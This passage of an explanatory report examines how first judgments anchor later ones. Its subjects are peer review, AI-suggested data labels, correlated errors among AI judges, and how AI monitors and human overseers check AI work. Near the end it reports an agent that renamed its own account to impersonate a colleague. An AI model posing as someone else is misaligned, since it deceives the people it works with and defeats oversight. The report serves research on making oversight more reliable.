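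The overall result is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues aimed to detect a gap of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they expected. By the standard formula, a trial this size with that much variation has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 points. The two versions of the paper differed by only about 0.5 points, so the trial could easily have missed anchoring even if reviewers had not changed their scores at all. The evidence scores are more informative, though some anchoring could still have gone undetected. Among the 26 participants with low confidence in their reviews, those who revised gave final overall scores half a point lower than those who saw the working chart from the start, but that group is too small to support a conclusion.

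Only 15 of the 54 people who saw the correction changed their overall score, even though the group's average nearly caught up. A low rate of revision therefore doesn't prove anchoring. To detect it, researchers need a comparison group that sees all the information at once.

The trial also left out the social side of peer review, since participants reviewed alone and nobody they knew would see them change their minds. The correction was a fact about the paper, which is easier to accept than a colleague's contrary opinion. The result is therefore encouraging for staged review that reveals new evidence, but less informative about staged review that reveals only a verdict.

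### When the other reviewer is an AI

Conferences have begun to give reviewers help from AI. The largest deployment was at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI gave no scores or recommendations.

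In a voluntary survey, 47% of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Only 14% said the AI had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 56% disagreed. Perhaps many of the concerns were minor, since respondents also thought the AI gave too much weight to small issues. Or respondents may have underestimated the AI's influence, as the dermatopathologists who said they ignored first diagnoses seem to have done. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to test these explanations.

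A randomized trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) did have a comparison group, but it tested a different kind of help. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had an AI system comment privately on submitted reviews. It pointed out vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the paper under review already answered. It had no access to the reviewers' scores, and its designers did not intend it to add its own criticisms. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

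This suggests that an AI could help an overseer without giving her a verdict to copy, by asking "Which result do you mean?" or pointing to a passage she overlooked. Such comments could still steer her if the AI questioned her criticisms but not her praise.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes another trial, which ICML ran in 2026. It randomly assigned reviewers to one of two policies on using language models. Reviewers under the more permissive policy could use a model in many ways or not at all, so the trial tests the effect of the policy but does not isolate the effect of reading an AI's opinion. A conference that already produces AI reviews could easily isolate that effect by showing the reviews to a random half of reviewers immediately and to the other half only after they had submitted their scores.

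### Why some reviewers moved and others did not

The grant reviewers and the ICML reviewers seem to have behaved very differently, but the two experiments varied different things. Grant reviewers first learned of anyone else's opinion from the invented scores, which all disagreed with their own. ICML reviewers had already read the other reviews when the first speaker opened the discussion. Real reviewers also sometimes agree with one another, and many never join the discussion, which helps explain why scores change less often at conferences than in the grant experiment.

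What reviewers saw mattered too. The corrected chart gave Liu and colleagues' participants a reason to change their scores that they could check for themselves. Reviewers who see only another score must decide how far to trust it, and both the grant reviewers and the physicians rating drugs seem to have done this without much regard to the source. The studies also tested different kinds of people. The most famous grant reviewers kept their scores more often than other grant reviewers did, while Liu and colleagues tested mainly students, who may have taken less pride in their first scores.

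In nearly half of cases, the grant reviewers' final scores differed from their initial independent judgments, which is a further reason to keep AI overseers' first answers.

### Measuring accuracy

None of these experiments shows whether revised scores are more accurate than first ones, because none compared real revisions with a right answer. Distance from the panel's average would be a poor measure of accuracy here, because reviewers who have seen the average can get closer to it just by copying. Teplitskiy and colleagues used that measure reasonably, for scores that people had given alone.

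The best test for papers would be to plant serious errors in some, leave others sound, and have reviewers score them before and after seeing one another's real scores. Other reviewers who had seen no scores could confirm that the errors were serious enough to justify rejection. Grant proposals have no known right answers, so a funder would have to support a random selection regardless of score and wait to see which projects produced results that other laboratories could reproduce.

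In both cases, the average of the revised scores should be compared with the average of the first scores. The first average requires no extra work from the reviewers, and it gives the most stubborn reviewer no more weight than anyone else. If the revised average is no better at picking out the flawed papers, the editor might as well use the first one.

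## Whether a reviewed AI label still counts as a human judgment

Peer reviewers normally write down a score before seeing anyone else's, but people who label data for AI systems often start with a model's label and approve or correct it. Developers use these labels to train new models and grade existing ones. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) calls its collection of 257 research papers a "human-validated corpus". Language models tagged the papers, then people checked every tag against the text and looked for missing ones. The name is fair because the checking was thorough, but nobody knows which tags those people would have chosen without the models' list.

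### Where the first judgment enters

Suppose a city health department has 200 quotations from public meetings and wants to know why residents got vaccinated. A language model reads each quotation and suggests themes, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people each see the quotation with the suggestions, and keep, drop or add themes. Software keeps every theme that at least three people chose. A developer then trains a model on those themes, or uses them as an answer key for grading models.

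The model's suggestion is the first judgment, and all five people see it before they vote. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one or two people make, but not a mistake that the suggestion leads most of them to make. The effective number of judges may then be close to one. If the developer uses the resulting answer key to grade the model that made the suggestions, the key partly reflects the model's own guesses.

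A search engine can supply the first judgment too. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition systems. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how its creators found pictures of whippets, for example, by typing "whippet" and related terms into search engines, and "whippet" became the proposed label for the results. Paid workers then selected the pictures that contained a whippet from a grid of these results. They didn't know what the other 999 classes were, so someone who couldn't tell a whippet from a similar dog had little chance of rejecting a wrong picture.

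Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the pictures showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Most of the workers who looked at those pictures had approved the labels.

### Five people and one suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how suggestions affect the labels people choose, using 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the experiment, workers labelled 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19, choosing from 20 themes. Some workers saw no suggestions. The others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4, either as a list of tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as themes already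 highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quotation in each condition.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score, with people's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 (list of tags) |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

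Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may be why they took longer. The experiment therefore shows that suggestions saved no time, but not that they slow people down. But in a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling the emotions in short texts took about 50% longer without the model's labels and agreed only slightly less, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. With two people and no correct answers to compare against, the test couldn't show whether labelling faster made the labels less accurate.

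Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Workers who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better, but they did no better on the check questions. The number of quotations labelled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19 when workers saw GPT-4's list of tags. A health department could easily draw a different conclusion about its residents from the labels made with that list.

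The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. Suppose GPT-4 gives a theme to 20 quotations and people working alone also give it to 20, but only eight quotations are on both lists. Both shares are 40%, so the F1 score is 0.4. If people instead see GPT-4's list first, accept 16 of its 20 choices and add four of their own, both shares rise to 80% and the score rises to 0.8, although GPT-4's answers haven't changed.

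The largest increase in the experiment was for the theme "health education and support", where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama, an open model from Meta, also scored higher when the answer key came from workers who had seen its suggestions. Its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions may also have made the labels better. If each of five people notices a theme that is really there 40% of the time, at least three of them notice it only 32% of the time, and a reminder would help. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) found that language experts at Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half the sentences where one belonged. The usual rate of omissions is probably lower, because most of the rechecked sentences were ones where a model had disagreed with the experts. GPT-4's score would rise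 whether its suggestions reminded people of real themes or led them to accept false ones, so the higher score is not evidence that GPT-4 is good at the task.

### An answer key that favours its source

A better test takes two systems, makes an answer key from each one's output, and grades both systems against both keys. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) did this with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Researchers commonly made answer keys by having people correct a parser's output, partly because an influential 1993 study of a related task had found this faster and better than starting from scratch.

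Five trained students at MIT produced three keys for the same 360 sentences. For the first, one student analysed each sentence from scratch and another corrected the analysis. For the second and third, students corrected the output of the parsers Turbo and RBG, respectively. The students didn't know whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
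|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis, corrected | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well on the first key, but each scored about three or four points higher than the other on the key that began as its own output. Each also scored higher on the other parser's key than on the human one. Taking suggestions from a different model than the one under test therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

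Another student then judged the points on which the keys differed, seeing the options in random order without their sources. The judges preferred the human key to each parser's key on 57% to 64% of the disputed points. When a student had approved something that only one of the parsers had proposed, the judges preferred the human version at least about three-quarters of the time. When both parsers had proposed it, the judges were more evenly divided. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggested that people review the parts on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

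### What a blind sample would reveal

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no labels to 10,000 items and gets 1,000 wrong. Reviewers who see its labels overturn 400 of the wrong ones and leave the rest unchanged. The records contain 400 corrections, so a manager reports that the AI has a 4% error rate. Its true error rate is 10%, and 6% of the final labels are still wrong.

If the developer grades the AI against the approved labels, it scores 96% instead of 90%. Suppose a rival model gets only 800 items wrong, and its errors are independent of the first AI's. Its true accuracy is 92%, but it scores 87%, nine points below the less accurate AI. The main reason is that it is marked wrong on 552 items where it is right and the approved label is wrong.

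To find the true error rate, the organisation could have people label a random 500 of the items without seeing the AI's labels. If those people made no mistakes, they would disagree with the AI on about 50 items, or 10%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.026,

so the estimate would be 10%, give or take 2.6 percentage points. That easily rules out 4%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 items.

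People make mistakes, so the organisation can't count every disagreement as an AI error. If the blind labellers err on 5% of items, independently of the AI, they will disagree with it on about 70 of the 500, which would suggest an AI error rate of 14%. If they are only as accurate as the unaided raters Jain and colleagues first tested, who were right 75% of the time, they will disagree with it on about 150, and three-quarters of those disagreements would be human mistakes.

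Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier case study on difficult images, in which their trained annotators looked again at labels that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had contradicted. In about half the cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. Some may have deferred too readily, since they could see the model's answer. It is safer to have a third person decide after seeing both labels in random order without their sources, as Berzak's student judges did.

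Even a perfect arbiter will miss the items on which the AI and the blind labeller made the same mistake. If labellers err 5% of the time, the arbiter misses only two or three of the AI's 50 errors. But if they err on 30% of the items that the AI gets wrong, perhaps because those items are hard for everyone, the arbiter misses 15 errors and the estimated error rate falls to 7%. The arbiter should therefore also check some of the items on which the two agreed.

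### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues looked for help that would inform people without steering them. Their test set contained 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and they wanted human labels for the 280 on which the AI rater was least confident. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI rater's output, and one saw a "debate" made of two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

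| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI rater was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

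Showing people quotations with reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI rater was right, raising accuracy to about 85%, but it also caused the most over-reliance when the rater was wrong. Showing only a verdict did not cause significant over-reliance, although a group of 72 could be too small to detect a moderate effect. Debate may have had no effect because people were given twice as much text as in any other condition and stopped reading.

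Accuracy improved significantly overall only when people saw the search results and quotations without the AI rater's conclusions. When the AI rater was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence may have been useful even when the AI rater drew the wrong conclusion from it.

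By these figures, the AI rater has a 60.5% chance of being right about one of the sentences before anyone checks. The chance rises to about 74% if an unaided person agrees with it, and to about 77% if a person shown the evidence agrees. So in this test, showing people evidence made them more accurate without making their agreement less informative.

Jain and colleagues then gave the evidence to a larger group of 264 people and took the majority label for each of the 280 sentences. The AI rater alone had been right on about 169 of them, a majority of unaided people on about 200, and a majority of people with the evidence on about 237. Combining the evidence-aided majority labels for the uncertain sentences with the AI rater's labels for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

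Practice may explain some of that gain, because the larger group was open to people who had already taken part. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full test set, up from 75.1%, and combining their labels with the AI rater's raised accuracy to 90.3%. By then, the AI rater's conclusions had begun to mislead people, and even the evidence no longer helped. As people improve, an AI's opinion on its hardest cases becomes less useful to them.

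Sending people only the uncertain cases also misses many errors. The AI rater correctly labeled 92% of the 1,638 sentences that no person would check under this arrangement, but there were so many of them that they contained about 125 of its roughly 236 errors on the full test set. A blind sample should therefore include cases where the AI is confident.

### Keeping the model out of the first answer

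Duolingo labels short sentences by what they suggest about the speaker, so that a child character in its app doesn't say "My wife is smart." Gao and colleagues had about 195,000 sentences with unreliable labels and could redo only a few thousand. They cite Schroeder's experiment among their reasons for hiding the model's answers until annotators had given their own. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's independent label unless there was clear evidence against it.

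A model still influenced which sentences people relabeled. The sample included about twice as many sentences where the label from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from the old one as sentences where the two matched. Gao and colleagues then graded the same model on those sentences, and they warn readers about the circularity. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the model's score, because the sample contains unusually many of the model's mistakes but also many sentences that people had mislabeled and the model got right.

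The written guidelines are a less obvious influence. GPT-4o helped find patterns in the old labels, experts turned these into rules, and versions of the rules then went into the models' instructions. Under one rule, a sentence about going fishing suggests that the speaker eats meat, even if the sentence is "I seldom go fishing." An annotator and a model that both follow this rule will agree without seeing each other's answers, which shows that the rule is clear but not that it is sensible.

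### When another approval adds nothing

Some labelling systems keep collecting reviews until confidence in a label is high enough to accept it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show how this can go wrong and propose a system that accounts for shared bias. At each step, the system can accept the current label, have another reviewer check it, request a fresh label, send the item to arbitration or leave it unresolved. Reviewers don't see one another's opinions, but a reviewer checking a label must see it.

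Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, and there is a separate 40% chance that reviewers share a bias in its favour. Without the bias, reviewers approve 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. With the bias, they approve 80% of both. A system that ignores the bias multiplies the odds that the label is right by four for each approval and divides them by four for each rejection. After 100 reviews with 80 approvals, it puts the probability that the label is right at almost 100%.

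A system that allows for the bias has two explanations for those approvals. The label may be right without any bias, which had a starting chance of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or it may be wrong with the bias at work, which had a starting chance of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Reviewers would approve the label 80% of the time in either case, so more reviews can't change the six-to-one ratio between the two explanations. The system's confidence in the label settles at about 86%. To learn more, it has to try something else, such as getting a fresh label that the bias affects differently.

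Approval can provide almost no information about whether the original judgment was right. In one set of deliberately tricky comparisons that Yang and colleagues analysed, later AI judgments supported the first choice about as often when it was wrong (68.5% of the time) as when it was right (68.8%).

Yang and colleagues also tested their system on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with the wrong label. The AI reviewers all received the same background account of each claim, which could be misleading. For a claim about *The Hobbit*, the account gave the publication date as 22 September 1937, one day late, and both the reviewer and the model that supplied a fresh label accepted that date. The system sent the claim to arbitration, where a model that hadn't received the account searched for evidence itself and got the date right.

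The system labelled all 40 claims correctly, and a version that ignored shared bias got 39. A simple rule that requests a fresh label, and goes to arbitration if it differs from the first, also got all 40, but the new system cost about 30% less. The new system did worse than a simpler version of itself when the researchers lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels. All the reviewers were AI models, so a test with people is still needed. Much of the accuracy came from having an arbiter that hadn't read the misleading account, which an organisation could arrange without the mathematics.

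### Choosing by what the labels are for

The best arrangement depends on what someone will do with the labels.

| | Training data | Evaluation data | Subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Costly for every item, but needed on a random sample | The best default, with arbitration | Best for learning what people think |
| Informed | Reasonable where the AI is rarely wrong | Inflates the score of the model that made the suggestions | Pulls people's opinions towards the model's |
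| Staged | Useful where people often miss labels | Works if a neutral arbiter settles disagreements | Useful if first answers stay separate |
| Evidence only | Promising for factual questions | Safer if the tested model didn't choose the evidence | Often has little evidence to show |

Training data can still be useful with some wrong labels, especially if the mistakes are scattered. The 600 errors that reviewers left in the earlier example are more worrying because they probably follow a pattern. A model that learns from them may repeat them as suggestions in the next round, and reviewers may approve them again. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, suggests having a second model pick out doubtful labels for people to redo. That would help with errors the second model can recognise, and a blind sample would show how many it misses.

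Evaluation data needs more protection because a biased answer key can reverse a ranking. Volkov and colleagues recommend giving trained annotators anonymous suggestions from a model, though they accept that these may still nudge people. Hiding the model's name keeps its reputation from swaying annotators, but they still see its answer. On the new labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 5.1 percentage points higher than on the old ones, while the strongest conventional image classifier hardly changed. Conventional classifiers train on ImageNet's labels and may have learned its mistakes, which could explain the difference without any bias in the new labels. But annotators are now rechecking the labels with suggestions from models of the same general kind as GPT-5.4, so part of any further gain could come from the suggestions. Having people label a few hundred of the images without seeing suggestions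 would help separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of correcting ImageNet's mistakes.

Subjective tasks may have no single right answer for an arbiter to find. If a researcher wants to know how many people find a joke offensive, and five people disagree, their disagreement is the result, and AI suggestions that make them agree would erase it. Suggestions can still remind people of themes they overlooked, so the researcher could show the suggestions after each person's first answer and record any additions separately. The dataset should then keep all five first answers as well as the majority label, and note what each person had seen before answering.

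## Whether layers of AI and human oversight fail together

Keeping five people's first answers is useful only if the five could have made different mistakes. The same is true of layered oversight, in which AI, humans and outside reviewers check the same system or output in turn. A company might have one AI model grade another's work, ask a person to look at whatever the grader rejects, and then invite outsiders to review the whole arrangement. This could amount to three independent checks or barely more than one, depending on how often the layers would miss the same problems without seeing each other's verdicts, and how much independence they lose when each sees the previous layer's verdict.

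### Nine AI judges, about two votes

Kohli asked nine language models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

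All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time.

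Kohli estimates that ten people would have been worth four to six independent judges. That comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer key comes from their own labels. On the 51 pairs that all the models got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", so the models may have a broader idea than people do of what counts as one. But the nine models were worth only 1.99 independent judges on RewardBench, a test with fixed right answers in which judges pick the better of two chatbot replies.

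Hossain and colleagues calculated the same correlation on RewardBench with different judges. Their main panel used five small open models, each with two styles of instructions, and those ten judges were worth 3.51. On a smaller set of 400 pairs, they compared several panels:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
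| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90% |
| All six and the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

The small models look more independent partly because they are bad at the task. A judge that often guesses makes scattered errors, which seldom coincide with other judges' errors. A higher effective number is therefore not enough reason to replace the three leading models with ten weak ones. But agreement among three leading models should count as evidence from fewer than one and a half independent judges.

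Wrongly treating every judge's vote as separate evidence can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues used panels of 100 pairs of replies to test whether their ten judges significantly preferred the better ones. On one type of question, the result was significant in 79% of panels when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

### Why another company's model helps little

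In Kohli's data, choosing judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and averaged 0.39 for two from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent ones, which is slightly fewer than for the original nine. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

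*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems may share, including training data, a common ancestor model, safety training and software tools. Choosing another vendor changes some of these, but both vendors' models have usually learned from much the same public text. A checker that works differently, such as a program that tests code by running it, is more likely to make different errors on the faults it covers.

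Models' errors may also grow more alike as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a statistic they call CAPA:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time even if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, the statistic is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For equally accurate models giving plain yes-or-no answers, this equals the correlation between their errors. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

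Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The questions were all multiple choice. Most of the models would now count as old, but the similarity among Hossain and colleagues' newer judges fits the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of the correlation. Two judges might each err on 4% of questions, independently of each other, while the answer key is wrong on another 4%. Both judges would be marked wrong whenever they correctly disagreed with the key, so their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. With the same key, the correlation between one of them and a judge that is right 66% of the time would be only about 0.09. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies,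 and 0.07 between a leading model and a small one.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the RewardBench key has that many mistakes. People could check by reviewing the pairs that all the leading models supposedly got wrong. If the models were right on most of them, the panels are more independent than they look.

### What remains when the verdict travels upward

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how independent two AI systems were at the start and how much of that independence they lost. A company's AI classifier had sorted 441 messages into three categories, getting 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 then classified those 222 again, once without the old label and once with it.

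| GPT-4.1's answer on the 222 errors | Old label hidden | Old label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 48 | 25 |
| Same wrong label as the classifier | 146 | 181 |
| The other wrong label | 28 | 16 |

GPT-4.1 repeated two-thirds of the classifier's errors without seeing them, so blind review could correct only 48 of the 222. Showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's label cut that number roughly in half. Across all 441 messages, the two systems' errors correlated at about 0.55 before either influenced the other.

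An AI's errors seem to overlap less with people's than with another AI's. On the sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI rater was least confident, its errors correlated at only about 0.10 with those of unaided people. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a person who is less accurate than a second AI judge may still catch more of what the first AI missed.

Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76% to 68%, and it changed 17 of its 167 right answers to the label supplied. Like the skin biopsy trial, this test measures how easily a wrong verdict can mislead, not the net effect of passing on verdicts that are sometimes right.

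In a larger experiment, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. Sometimes they also saw a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note, by as much as 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the scores of two of those seven changed very little. On one writing task, GPT-4.1's scores fell by about the same amount whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. Anchoring should lower scores more when the previous score is lower, so the model may have been reacting to the fact that the text had already failed.

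Telling the judge, GPT-4.1, to ignore the earlier verdict removed the average loss of accuracy on the company's messages but did not reduce the shift in scores on a summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that shift bigger.

Even a warning that works can increase false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that had a set of documents and a separate record about whether they were up to date. The judges relied on the record and missed problems visible in the documents. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back the false alarms they had raised with only the documents. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, but an overseer needs to weigh both.

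### A detailed record can make an AI overseer suspicious

AI systems often submit an account of their work with the result, such as "checked the price, compared the reviews, confirmed the opening hours". *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, tested whether an impressive account leads the next overseer to approve bad work. The experiment is unrelated to the public-services analysis of the same name.

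Five AI overseers judged restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the overseers always had the customer review that revealed any problem. Some saw no account of the work, while others saw a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a walkthrough that also claimed to have rechecked one requirement. For the flawed recommendations, this was the requirement they broke.

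The overseers rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations in every version. But they also rejected more of the good ones when they saw an account, 60% with a detailed account compared with 39% with none. For Qwen3-Next, an open model, that rate rose from 58% to 96% with the longest account, while the rates for two Claude models changed much less.

Chen and colleagues analysed this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell good from bad from how readily it rejects. Let *H* be the share of flawed work the overseer rejects, *F* the share of sound work it rejects, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

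sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

An overseer that rejects 98% of flawed work and 31% of sound work has a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a criterion of −0.8. One that rejects 99.4% and 50% has the same sensitivity, but its criterion is −1.3. The second overseer rejects more work of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart. In the experiment, longer accounts mainly moved the criterion. However, the overseers caught nearly every flaw from the start, so the test left almost no room for an account to improve detection. It also provides little evidence about flaws that are hard to see.

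Much of the suspicion arose because the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described. About 60% of the mistaken rejections cited this. With the longest account, adding the names cut the three open models' mistaken rejections by 21 to 32 percentage points, but longer accounts still made those models more suspicious.

If half of all outputs are flawed, these figures imply that a detailed account is worthwhile only when a missed flaw is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true of a dangerous output. But someone has to review the false alarms, and a person who has cleared 50 in a row may not read the next flagged output carefully.

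### People who know that the AI is usually right

Blinding can't remove what a human overseer already believes about an AI system. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always, which most people who check a good model already know. The participants then judged the model's answers to questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

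In the first study, people gave a probability for each answer, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. They would have done better by copying the model's original answers.

The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group had a clearer advantage on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. If the arguments made no difference on the questions the model got right, the overall gap of four points would mean a gap of about 16 points on the questions it got wrong.

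The arguments also made people less deferential to the model. Someone who started at 50% would typically end up about 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and about 74% confident with them. Since the model was usually right, this caution made people's probabilities slightly less accurate on average. An organisation that rewarded overseers for average accuracy could therefore discourage the caution that helps them catch errors.

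Participants overcame the model's wrong answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when they asked. In another 40, participants noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from information it gave. The study used models from 2023, and newer ones may contradict themselves less often when they are wrong.

In the second study, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, and in the first wave the people who had it did slightly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were useful.

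People still grew more confident in wrong answers as they did their research, even in the second wave, where each right answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. If GPT-4 described a legal rule correctly but misapplied it, finding the rule on a law firm's website would feel like confirmation of the whole answer.

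A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with four to six for the others. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small, but this is the pattern one would expect if GPT-4's answers led people to make the same mistakes, and average accuracy alone would not reveal it.

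### Investigating an alert

When an AI monitor reads the log of another AI system's work and raises an alert, a human investigator has to decide whether anything is wrong. The monitor could give the investigator its score, its reasons or only the raw log.

A score is quick to read but gives the investigator nothing to check. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI judge used a risk score from an earlier model in an experimental system for spotting money laundering, changing the score while keeping the evidence the same. The system's standard judge, a small Llama model, changed its verdict with the score in nearly every case. When clear evidence contradicted the score, it still followed the score 96% of the time. The standard instructions told it to match its verdict to the score, and it followed the score less often under neutral instructions. Larger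 models followed the evidence more often when they could understand it. But on real Bitcoin transactions described only by anonymous numbers, all four models followed the score every time under the standard instructions.

Reasons are more useful because they tell the investigator where to look, but they may not explain why the alert exists. In the money-laundering system, a fixed rule about suspicious wallets could flag a transaction regardless of the judge's verdict. The rule accounted for about 94% of the flags by Chaughule and colleagues' measure, but the judge still wrote the justification. The reasons can also look better supported than they are. When the researchers swapped in regulations that didn't apply to the case, the judge often quoted them anyway, and the automatic citation check approved every quotation because the words were genuine.

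The raw log takes longest to read but may contain what the monitor overlooked. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the crucial error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

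They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A summary saying "waiting for Alex Turner" would have sounded normal, but the log shows the renamed account. Across the failed runs, the error tended to appear early and its symptoms much later, so an investigator who reads only the part of the log around the alert may never find the cause.

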